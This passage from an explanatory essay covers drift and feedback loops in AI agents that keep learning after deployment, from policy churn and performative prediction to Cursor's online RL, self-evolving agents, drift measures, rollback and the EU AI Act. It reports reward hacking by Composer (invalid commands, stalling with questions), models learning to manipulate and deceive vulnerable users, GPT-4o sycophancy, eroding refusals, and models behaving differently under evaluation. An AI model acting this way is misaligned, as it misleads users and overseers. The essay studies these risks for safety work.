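A year later, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often such agents change their preferred actions. In a typical run on Atari, a single gradient update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median guess was 1,000. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states. A single update after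 testing one of these agents would therefore change its preferred action in about one state in 20.

For a policy that always takes its preferred action, 10% churn is an average total variation of 0.1 per update, so a bound that adds up the changes allows a completely different policy after ten updates. These agents go through about 10 million updates, and their preferred action in each state changes a million times on average. They still play well, partly because many of the changes make little difference to the score. An owner can't assume that changes to a rare refusal are equally harmless, even though they may not affect the reward either.

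Schaul and colleagues then looked for the cause. Churn stayed high when they froze the data distribution, and again when they replaced the moving targets with actual returns. It dropped sharply when they trained only a linear layer. They attribute churn to noisy updates that change a network whose weights affect every state. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes in more detail how churn in the values causes churn in the policy, which in turn biases later value updates.

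Suppressing churn reduces exploration. Double-DQN normally takes a random action 1% of the time, but in many games it did just as well without random actions because churn varied its behavior enough. Performance often collapsed when the agent took no random actions and also acted from a copy of the network that changed rarely. A tight step limit could have the same effect by removing the accidental exploration that corrects underestimates.

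### When the data responds to the model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the third kind of shift. Its opening example is a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on the new defaults, it learns partly from the effects of its own predictions.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters. Retraining means deploying θ, collecting the data that results, finding the parameters with the lowest loss on that data and deploying those instead. Whether this process settles depends on three numbers:

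- The sensitivity ε measures how strongly the data responds. If two models' parameters differ by Δ, their data distributions differ by at most εΔ. The measure is the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Moving the parameters or a data point by some distance changes the slope by at most β times that distance.
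- The strong convexity γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. At a distance x from the minimum, the slope is at least γx. (This γ is unrelated to the discount factor.)

If two models' parameters differ by Δ, swapping one model's data for the other's changes the slope of the loss by at most βεΔ. The slope on the first dataset is zero at that dataset's best parameters, so the slope on the second dataset is at most βεΔ there. Since the slope grows by at least γ per unit of distance, the best parameters for the second dataset are at most βεΔ/γ away. Retraining therefore multiplies the gap between any two models by at most βε/γ. If ε is below γ/β, this factor is less than 1, so each round changes the model less than the round before. The model approaches parameters that retraining leaves unchanged, which Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable.

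The same argument limits the total movement. If the first retraining moves the parameters by s, later rounds cannot take them further than s/(1 − εβ/γ) from where they started. So a strong enough reduction at each step does produce an anchored limit, as long as users always respond to the same model in the same way.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining may not converge if any one of the conditions is unmet. Deep networks don't meet the curvature condition, since their loss has flat directions and more than one minimum. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the framework by making the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters, which makes sense when different weights can produce the same behaviour.

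The conditions can also be stricter than necessary. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank scoring 18,357 people, who could change three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer. Full retraining settled within a few rounds when people responded weakly but did not settle when they responded strongly. A single gradient step each round also settled when responses were weak, even though every tested value of ε was too high for the theorem to guarantee it.

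### A step gate and an anchored gate

In an example from one of the proofs, the data has a mean of 1 + εθ. The learner minimises squared error, so it sets θ to the latest mean. Here β equals γ, and retraining settles if ε is below 1.

With ε = 0.5 and a start at 0, θ goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and settles at 2. With ε = 1.05, it never settles:

| Deployed θ | Data mean | Change since last round | Change since first round |
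|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 2.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.10 | 2.15 |
| 3.15 | 4.31 | 1.16 | 3.31 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 19.60 | 21.58 | 1.98 | 20.58 |
| 21.58 | 23.66 | 2.08 | 22.66 |

Suppose the owner adds a gate that stops learning when the mean moves by more than 2 in one round. This gate doesn't trigger until θ is about 21.6. A gate that instead stops learning when the mean is more than 2 away from its first value triggers after two rounds of feedback, when θ is 2.05. If ε is exactly 1, the mean rises by 1 every round, so the first gate never triggers.

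The anchored gate measures how far the mean has moved from its first value, not whether the loop will settle. With ε = 0.8, θ settles at 5, but the gate still fires because the mean ends up 4 higher than it started. That alarm is correct for an owner who wants the agent to stay near the tested version.

The effect of a penalty also depends on which version it pulls the learner towards. Perdomo and colleagues suggest adding a quadratic penalty to help retraining settle. Adding 0.5θ² to the loss of the learner with ε = 1.05 pulls θ towards the tested value of 0. Each retraining then multiplies gaps by 1.05/1.5 = 0.7, and θ settles at about 2.2. If the penalty instead pulls θ towards the latest version, the factor is 1.55/1.5 = 1.03, so θ grows more slowly than it would without a penalty, but still without limit. The penalty anchored to the tested value reduces plasticity, because the learner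 settles 1.1 below the mean, which is about 3.3 at that point.

### Stable does not mean best

A performatively stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but another model might produce data that is easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Suppose a group of people has a 70% chance of some outcome, and a confident prediction raises that chance. The stable model predicts 75%, and the outcome then happens 75% of the time. The model with the lowest error after deployment predicts 83%, although the outcome happens only 77% of the time. Its overconfidence lowers the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183 because it makes people more predictable.

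Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable models can be far from optimal and propose ways to find the optimum directly. For an owner worried about influence over users, however, the optimal model can be worse than a stable one, because successfully influencing users counts as an improvement in the search for the optimum.

Sometimes there is no stable model. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is a half or less, and 0 whenever it is higher. Retraining on the latest data then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Real responses can be almost as abrupt. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite Wisconsin schools, where students' chances of graduating jump at the predicted score that qualifies them for extra help.

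Farina and Perdomo show that randomising over several versions avoids the problem. A learner's regret is its total loss minus the loss of the best single model on the same data. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, a random choice among the T versions is stable up to an error of regret/T. This holds however the data changes in response to the model, provided losses are bounded. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) adds that when the conditions of the 2020 theorem hold, one can turn such a mixture into a single stable model.

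The theorem is strong, but the stability it guarantees is a weak property. If the owner restricts θ to values between 0 and 100 in the loop with ε = 1.05, the only single model that is stable is θ = 100, which is as far from the tested version as the range allows. With a mixture, evaluators also have to test many versions instead of one.

### Performative reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the environment's response to an agent's policy can change both the rewards and where each action leads. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy stable if, in the environment that policy produces, no other policy would get more reward. They give an example with one state and two actions, *a* and *b*. If the agent chooses *a* with probability θ, the reward is ½ − εθ for *a* and ½ + εθ for *b*. Always choosing *b* is stable and gives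 a reward of 0.5 per step. With ε = 0.2, choosing *a* 25% of the time gives an average of 0.525, because it raises the reward for *b*.

The guarantee that small, careful updates never lower the return also fails in this example. At θ = ¼, the agent observes an average reward of 0.45 for a and 0.55 for b, so switching entirely to b should raise its overall average from 0.525 to 0.55. But b's reward drops to 0.5 once the agent switches, and the overall average falls by 0.025. Smaller steps towards b also lower the average, but by less. TRPO's penalty accounts for the new states that a policy visits, but treats the rewards and transitions as fixed.

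Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated optimisation settles if the environment responds smoothly and the objective includes a strong enough penalty. The penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared visit counts for every state and action, with later visits discounted, and the proof requires

λ > 12S^(3/2)(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴

S is the number of states, ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of rewards and transitions, and γ is again the discount factor. With 10 states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ has to be about 2 million. If there are five actions, the penalty is then at least 2 million, while the return can't exceed 10 when rewards are at most 1. An agent with this objective would spread its visits as evenly as it could and almost ignore its rewards.

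*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the convergence result to environments with linear structure. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes this line of research for pursuing stable policies that may be suboptimal, and seeks an algorithm that finds an optimal policy.

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, drops the assumption that the environment responds smoothly and works with mixtures of policies. A mixture is locally stable if no change of action looks worthwhile in the states that its own policies visit. Global stability also takes account of the states that a rival policy would visit. Mandal proves that a fairly simple algorithm approaches local stability however the environment responds, with an error that shrinks in proportion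 to 1/√T. He also constructs an environment in which local stability can be achieved exactly but no mixture gets within a fixed distance of global stability. An agent can therefore look settled only because it doesn't visit the states that would lead it to act differently, like the assistant that gave up on library A.

Reaching approximate global stability requires a limit on how much the agent's policy can change the transitions, and some error remains even then. Ignoring constant factors, with γ = 0.99 and a transition range of 0.001, the unavoidable error is about 0.1 on a scale of 100. The guaranteed error bound for Mandal's algorithm is 990, which is larger than the whole scale and so doesn't limit the error.

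### An environment that remembers

Low regret can also be misleading. Standard regret compares the learner with a fixed alternative in the situations that the learner's own actions led to. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that this comparison loses much of its meaning when the environment reacts to past actions. They define policy regret, which compares the learner's total loss with the loss it would have had by following the alternative from the beginning.

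No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every environment. For any learner, there is an environment that penalizes one action it might take in the first round. If the learner takes that action first, it loses 1 in every later round, whatever it does. Otherwise it loses nothing. A learner with a 50% chance of taking that action first expects to lose about 500 over 1,000 rounds, while always taking a different action would have lost nothing. Its standard regret is still zero, because after the first round all actions have the same loss. A coding assistant could be in this position if one early disaster permanently lost its users' trust.

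Farina and Perdomo's theorem shares this weakness because it relies on standard regret, which compares models on the data that the deployed versions produced. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether a different history would have been better.

The situation improves if the environment forgets. Suppose losses depend only on the current action and the last m actions. Arora and colleagues let the learner repeat each action for a block of τ rounds, with τ larger than m, and learn only from the block's average loss. If the original algorithm has a regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the new one has

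policy regret ≤ τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

For a standard algorithm with two actions, a memory of ten rounds and blocks of 350 rounds, the bound over a million rounds is about 87,000, or 0.09 per round. For a deployed assistant, this suggests keeping each version unchanged long enough for users to adapt before judging it, because frequent updates mix users' responses to the current version with their responses to earlier ones. However, nobody knows in advance how long users' memories are, and the theorem gives no useful bound if users never forget.

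### Learners that influence their own feedback

A recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions or by making its users easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls the incentive to change users hidden if the learner doesn't act on it. Ordinary training often hides this incentive because its updates reward accuracy on current users and give no credit for changing future ones. In the paper's experiments, adding meta-learning, an outer process that tunes the learner based on its longer-term results, could reveal the incentive. In a simulated recommender, strong meta-learners gained accuracy partly by changing who used the system, even though the stated goal stayed the same. A company that repeatedly keeps whichever version has the best long-term user statistics is running a similar outer process.

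In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme ways of getting good ratings, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else. Further safety training and filtering by another language model helped in some settings but backfired in others.

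The 2% result shows that a limit on average change can miss a large change affecting few users. If a policy changes completely for 2% of users and not at all for the rest, its average total variation is only 0.02, well within a limit of 0.05. A tester who samples 100 users at random has a 13% chance of missing the vulnerable group. A cap that applies in every state would catch the change, provided that the state includes whatever the model uses to recognise these users. The users were simulated, so the experiments show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it happens with real people.

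In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

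According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary, offline evaluations before release missed the model's sycophancy. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because of good results in A/B tests, which compare versions on small groups of users. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback. An A/B test has the same limitation if it measures how people react to flattery this week and not how they feel about it after a month.

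OpenAI collected the ratings, trained a new version of GPT-4o offline and released it with fixed weights, so the ratings affected the deployed model only when the company chose to release an update. OpenAI could inspect the update before release and restore an earlier version afterwards. An agent that updates itself from the same ratings would have the same incentive, but its owner could inspect and reverse updates only if the system were built to allow it.

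### Agents that earn reward for novelty

Some designers deliberately reward exploration. Lindegaard, Vinje and Severinsen (2022), in *Intrinsic Rewards from Self-Organizing Feature Maps for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use fuzzy ART to decide what counts as new. Each observation earns the agent a bonus of

bonus = k/√N

where N is the number of times the observation's category has come up and k is a positive constant. They tested it on Ordeal, a small game in which the player must fetch a sword before meeting a dangerous duck. Rewards in the game are rare, so an agent without a bonus has little reason to search for the sword. With the bonus, the agent reached a human level of play after about as much training as an established method called ICM, while another method, RND, did worse at all the settings they tried.

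A bonus like this would make the assistant that gave up on library A try it again. If each library has its own category and k is 2, the bonus is about 1.4 for A after two tries, but only 0.02 for B after 10,000.

A problem arises when the same categories also determine where the agent may learn freely. In Lindegaard and colleagues' design, the categories only set the bonus, and PPO does the learning. But if unfamiliar inputs also allow the agent to learn new behaviour, a novelty bonus rewards it for finding them. With k = 2, a hundred visits to one category yield a total bonus of about 37, while one visit to each of a hundred new categories yields 200. The agent may seek out strange requests, including ones from attackers, or random noise, which can keep producing new categories for a very long time.

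This undermines any bound that depends on how often the agent meets unfamiliar inputs. For example, the earlier bound of 0.069 on average change relied on a cap of 0.05 in familiar states and on the agent making only 2% of its decisions elsewhere. The owner measured that 2% on a version that had no reason to look for the gate. For a novelty-seeking agent that makes 80% of its decisions in unfamiliar states, the bound is 0.81.

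Requiring the agent to use the tested policy in unfamiliar states brings the average back to 0.05, but it doesn't keep the agent in familiar states. A cap of 0.05 lets the agent take a previously avoided action one time in 20. An agent that does so has a 99.4% chance of taking that action at least once in 100 decisions. If the action leads somewhere new, the agent arrives with a policy that evaluators never tried there. The category boxes still stay within their size limit, so the old memories remain protected even though the agent has left the situations they describe.

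### Which guarantees survive

The earlier methods differ in what they assume about the environment, so a response from users affects them differently:

| Guarantee | When users respond to the agent |
|---|---|
| Size limit on a fuzzy ART category | Survives, because it holds for any inputs in any order |
| Cap on change from the tested policy in every state | Survives for the agent's actions, but not for their results |
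| Fixed number of updates, each with a cap in every state | Survives in the same way |
| Higher return after every update | Fails, because rewards and transitions can change after the update |
| Approval of a new version using old logs | Fails if users would treat the new version differently |
| Retraining that settles | Survives if the response is weak enough, as when ε is below γ/β |

The guarantees that hold without assumptions about how people respond to the agent concern its own memory or action probabilities, which its owner can calculate and control. Guarantees about reward, safety in use or the mix of future requests also depend on what other people do.

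In the earlier case, word spreads and malware rises from 1% to 20% of requests. If the tested assistant complies with 1% of malware requests, it starts by helping with malware in one request out of 10,000. An anchored cap of 0.05 lets its compliance rise to 6%, so it can end up helping in 120 requests out of 10,000 without exceeding the cap. The change in policy multiplies the rate by six, and the change in what users request multiplies it by 20, so an owner who monitors only the policy will miss most of the increase.

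## Agents that update in use, and limits on their drift

Some systems already change while people use them, through updates to stored text, to an adapter beside frozen weights, or to all of a model's weights. Most chatbots still have frozen weights, but some coding tools update theirs, perhaps because programmers accept or reject the tools' output so quickly.

### Retraining on users' responses

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, resembles the coding assistant in the earlier examples. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. As Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the company turns users' responses into rewards. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

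0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

Each update moves the weights along the average of R(s, a) ∇log π(a|s), where R is the reward, π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction that makes the action more likely. The average is correct only if the suggestions came from the version that Cursor is about to update. Cursor therefore must release each new version to users before the next update, and one round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The formula also treats the mix of states as fixed, although an accepted suggestion changes the code that the next request starts from.

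The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers otherwise worked as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. Most of the gain came from withholding bad suggestions. Users can't respond to a suggestion they never see, so updates based on their responses may be slow to correct the model when it withholds a good one.

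Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026). Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, derives rewards from users' responses and adjusts all the weights. It then evaluates the new version and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours.

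In A/B tests, this improved Composer 1.5 modestly. The rate at which its edits stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%.

Composer also exploited two gaps in the reward during training. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures were then not penalized. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since code it didn't write couldn't lower its reward. The editing rate fell until staff noticed and changed the reward.

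Jackson and colleagues argue that live training creates more opportunities for such cheating than simulation does, but also makes it harder to get away with, because real users want their work done. The argument seems right for errors that annoy users, but is less convincing for behaviour they like, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update.

Evaluations before release are a safeguard, but their effect depends on what the new version is compared with. Jackson and colleagues describe checking whether it is worse than the previous version, but give no threshold. Such a check works like a limit on the size of each step, so small losses that each pass can add up over many updates. In a Cursor talk published by AI Engineer (2026), user feedback also shapes the evaluations. This keeps them relevant, but evaluations that change with their users can't serve as a fixed reference.

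### Training an adapter while the agent works

CLaaS, a prototype that Fallah and colleagues presented in June 2026, runs behind an ordinary chat interface and updates its agent without a fixed release cycle. One processor runs the agent while another trains an adapter on the agent's stored conversations and their rewards. The system then loads the new adapter into the running agent. The published algorithm does not test the adapter between training and loading.

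In the experiment, Qwen3-8B had to obey complex rules in its instructions while another model, posing as a user, tried to make it break them. The attacker adapted as the agent improved. Before any training, its attacks reduced the agent's compliance with the rules from 54.3% to 27.2%. The researchers divided 100 scenarios into five groups and averaged the results of nine runs:

| Method | Success on groups not yet seen | Forgetting (points) | Final success on all groups |
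|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| Examples in the prompt | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

The last three rows are reinforcement learning methods that train the adapter. SDPO, which also learns from written feedback, did best by far. The final scores include scenarios that the agent had trained on, so the first column is a better measure of how it handles new attacks. Forgetting here means lower scores on earlier scenarios of the same kind, so it doesn't show whether the adapter damaged other skills, such as programming.

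CLaaS saves data by reusing each conversation for several updates. With REINFORCE++, results improved as the maximum age of a conversation rose from 1 update to 25, but training became unstable at 50 because the policy that had produced the oldest conversations differed too much from the current one. CLaaS uses PPO's clipping to restrain each update relative to the version of the agent that produced the conversation. Newer conversations come from newer versions, so clipping doesn't keep the agent close to the tested version. The original model does remain intact beneath the adapter.

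### Learning by editing text

An agent can also learn with frozen weights by changing its instructions and notes. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of doing this, all with Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. ReasoningBank saves a lesson after each task and retrieves the one from the most similar task. GEPA rewrites a section of the instructions that applies to every task. Meta-Harness can edit the instructions, the memory files and the program that runs the agent, and it keeps an edit only if accuracy improves on the current kind of task.

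The agents worked through blocks of 50 tasks, such as database queries, requests to software services and science experiments in a text-based simulation. The researchers didn't tell them where one block ended and the next began. The table compares the agents with an unmodified agent that scored 62.0%, in percentage points averaged over four sequences. "Loss" combines any fall below the unmodified agent's score before a block begins and any forgetting after the block ends.

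| Method | Gain right after a block | Loss outside the block | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

GEPA produced the largest gains and also the largest losses, because each new rule applied to every task. After two blocks of database work, its agent scored 6.8 points below the unmodified agent on a type of service request it hadn't yet encountered. The agent's instructions now favoured exploring the data over asking the user for missing details. An owner who retested the agent only on its recent kinds of work would have missed this drop.

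The worst forgetting occurred when similar requests required opposite behaviour. In one block, users left out details and the agent had to ask for them. In the next, users supplied everything, and needless questions counted against the agent. After the first block, GEPA's agent asked for details in 29.8% of the cases that lacked them. After the second, it asked in only 11.2%, and its gain on those cases had shrunk from 15.5 points to 2.5.

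No novelty threshold could keep ReasoningBank from retrieving lessons from the wrong block, because the average similarity between a request and its closest match was about 0.84 whether the match came from the same block or the other one. By the end, for 52% of the requests with missing details, ReasoningBank retrieved a lesson from the block in which asking was wrong.

Meta-Harness's check rejected at least half of the proposed edits in two of the sequences. Removing the check raised the losses in those sequences from 0.3 to 3.1 points and from 0.5 to 5.5 points. But the check covered only current tasks, so it couldn't protect performance on other tasks. In the longest sequence, Meta-Harness still lost 4.4 points outside the block it was learning.

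### When ordinary experience weakens refusals

Those scores measure usefulness, but an agent's safety can also decline, even without an attacker. Shao and colleagues call this "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025). One of their coding agents refused 99.4% of harmful requests before it accumulated a memory of its own earlier work, and 54.4% afterwards. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although the model's weights hadn't changed. This may be because a memory of completed tasks contains many examples of compliance and few of refusal.

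*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, argues that harmless information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it too widely. Suppose a security tester has permission to attack one company's server, and a coding assistant notes that the tester's attack scripts are authorised. The note is correct for that project, but if the assistant later condenses it into a rule that this user may always have attack scripts, the rule is wrong for the next project. If the rule enters the team's shared memory, it is wrong for the tester's colleagues too.

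An operator who deletes the original note may leave the rule condensed from it in place. Chen, Feng and colleagues found little evidence on repairing such derived material, or on whether a fault returns once the agent resumes learning. A recovery is harder to prove than an attack because someone has to check the places where the influence could reappear, while a single success proves that an attack works.

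### Bounded updates and the case for text

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 forum post, calls updates unbounded if they can take an agent arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested, and bounded if they can't. The post treats this distinction as a matter of degree, and separately distinguishes updates that people can read from ones they can't. Limiting how far an agent's behaviour can move from a fixed reference point makes updates bounded in this sense, but limiting only the size of each update doesn't.

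The post expresses hope that companies won't release agents with unbounded updates to the public, but predicts that open-source developers will do so once continual learning is widespread. If those agents turn out to be much more capable, other companies will have a reason to follow.

*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* cites the common view that employees need six months or more in a job before they are productive overall. Agents could gain similar experience by learning in use, and simulations can't easily replace it. A developer can copy a software project and let a thousand agents practise on it, but an online shop would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Learning in use could also improve safety, as the forum post notes, because developers could retrain an agent soon after a fault appeared.

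Owners can get some of these benefits by storing what the agent learns as text. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends keeping recent facts and preferences in a memory outside the model, where operators can correct or delete them. Stable patterns may eventually justify changing the weights, but such changes should be less frequent and should have to pass regression tests, which check that old abilities still work. Monitors can also read the stored text. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* suggests that models might eventually hold six months of work in their input. If they can, changing the weights may become unnecessary for many jobs.

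One objection is that text can't hold enough of what an agent learns. The forum post quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that inventing whole new fields and then building on them would require changing the weights. The experimental evidence is mixed. In the CLaaS tests, the agent performed slightly worse with examples in its prompt than with no learning at all, while in Continual Learning Bench a plain text record produced the largest gain.

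Readable text isn't necessarily safe either. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *DriftGuard* that a misleading memory can change an agent's actions and the outcome of its task. A short instruction never to refuse could alter behaviour more than thousands of small weight changes, so limiting the length of a memory file doesn't limit drift. The advantage of text is that people can inspect it and can restore the tested version by deleting all of it, if nothing else has changed.

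Any learning in use also makes a system less uniform. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart, an IBM architect, says that fixed weights build trust because what worked yesterday should work today. He says a learning model, by contrast, could behave differently for different users. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. If it updated 100 of them every five hours, it would have about 480 new versions to check every day.

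### Measuring drift on test cases

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring deployed models to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators examined, and automatically re-evaluating them if they drift too far. It also suggests keeping detailed logs of what a model learns, and separating the parts that hold safe behaviour from the parts that learn. It describes these ideas as undeveloped and doesn't specify a distance measure or a threshold.

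Abbas and colleagues propose a simple measure that could fill part of the gap:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here x is a request from the system's normal work, and g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t produces, such as answering, declining, handing over to a person or authorising an action. To estimate D, the owner runs two consecutive versions on the same test cases and calculates the share of outcomes that differ. If 12 out of 3,000 differ, the estimate is 0.4%.

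A change may be an improvement, so Abbas and colleagues use the measure to find cases that people should inspect. The measure misses changes in the content of answers. If the coding assistant starts to write insecure code, the outcome still counts as an answer, so D doesn't change. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the answers for correctness as well.

Randomness complicates the count. If a version refuses a certain request 90% of the time and otherwise complies, two runs of the same version will disagree 18% of the time. An owner can measure this noise by running the tested version twice.

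An update that changes no decisions in a test can still change many in use. Suppose outcomes aren't random and none of 3,000 independently chosen cases changes. If the true rate of change is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The owner can therefore give 0.1% as a 95% upper limit on the rate. At one million decisions a day, that still allows up to 1,000 changed decisions daily. Lowering the limit to ten a day would require about 300,000 test cases with no changes.

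The calculation also assumes that nobody used the test cases to choose the update. A version that changes 0.2% of decisions has only about a 0.25% chance of showing no change in 3,000 cases. But a five-hour cycle produces about 300 candidates in two months. If each changed that many decisions and passed or failed independently, the chance that at least one passed would be roughly even. The owner therefore needs both fresh cases and a permanent set, as Abbas and colleagues recommend.

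D compares consecutive versions, so a cap on D limits only how much each release can change. Suppose the cap lets each release change three of the 3,000 test outcomes (0.1%). After 100 releases, or about three weeks at Cursor's pace, 300 outcomes (10%) could differ from those of the tested version.

The same measure works as an anchored limit if the owner compares every new version with the tested one. A limit of 30 changed outcomes, or 1%, would stop this series at the eleventh release if none of the changes cancelled out. It would also block improvements once earlier changes had used up the limit. Re-evaluation addresses this problem. Evaluators examine the current version and, if they approve it, make it the new reference. Frequent approvals would turn the anchored limit back into a series of steps, though each step would have been fully examined.

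All these figures apply only to requests like those in the test set. If 1% of the cases are malware requests, the set contains 30 of them. If none of the responses to those 30 change, the 95% upper limit for malware requests is 9.5%, not 0.1%. At one million requests a day, 1% of them for malware, that limit corresponds to about 950 changed responses a day. If malware rose to 20% of requests, as in the earlier case, it would correspond to about 19,000.

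Owners can reduce this problem by testing rare but dangerous requests separately and in large numbers. Abbas and colleagues also propose capping the probability of each kind of severe failure, separately for each affected group of people. These caps limit harm directly, whereas D only counts changes. The researchers leave the value of each cap to be chosen for each use.

Testing a learning system can change it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a model might learn to recognise evaluations and behave more cautiously in them, and that continuous evaluation could add the tests to its training data. An owner can keep test sessions out of the learning data, but ordinary users may ask similar questions. The Initiative suggests checking whether the internal features that produce refusals remain after each update. These checks could take less work than testing thousands of prompts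 and might reveal damage before behaviour changes, but the tools for tracking features as a model learns don't yet exist.

### Rolling back, releasing slowly and retraining

When a check fails, the owner can return to an earlier version by deleting notes, switching off an adapter or restoring saved weights. Restoring old weights is simple if the owner has kept a copy, but it discards useful lessons along with bad ones. If the agent updates every five hours, a fault that staff notice after a week could be more than 30 versions old.

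Restoring an earlier version of the software doesn't undo the effects of the faulty one. Insecure code may already be in customers' programs, and users may have formed new habits. The fault can also return if the restored version trains on conversations that the faulty one produced. An owner needs a log that links each update to its data, so that staff can exclude those conversations and find any notes derived from them.

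Staged release limits the damage by giving a new version to a small share of users first. Suppose 1% of a million daily decisions go to the new version, and it has a serious fault that appears once in 10,000 decisions. In five hours, the new version makes about 2,080 decisions, which gives a 19% chance of the fault appearing at least once. Waiting three days raises the chance to 95%, but by then a five-hour cycle would have produced 14 more versions. Slower release also means training on older data, which Cursor tries to avoid.

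Developers can also retrain an agent regularly towards its intended behaviour. The forum post suggests doing a small amount before each daily release. Whether this limits drift depends on how strongly it corrects large deviations. Suppose each day's use raises the assistant's compliance with malware requests by one percentage point, and retraining then removes 20% of the total deviation from the intended behaviour. The deviation after retraining approaches but never exceeds four points. If retraining instead removes a constant 0.8 points a day, the deviation grows by 0.2 points a day and reaches 20 points after 100 days.

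The first pattern produces an anchored limit because the correction grows with the distance from a fixed target. It works only if the retraining examples cover the behaviour that has drifted and the drift from each day's updates is bounded. Retraining also produces a new version that needs its own evaluation.

### What regulators require

The EU's AI Act has two provisions on high-risk systems that keep learning after release. High-risk systems include AI for hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices, but not most coding assistants.

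Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and to take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. This addresses one form of self-induced shift. The article sets no maximum for drift and provides no method for measuring it.

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider specified it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Later changes are therefore judged against what was set at that assessment, but the article sets no numerical limit, and the provider proposes how much the system may change. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list,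 the provider also carries out the assessment itself.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. In May 2026, the EU's legislators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

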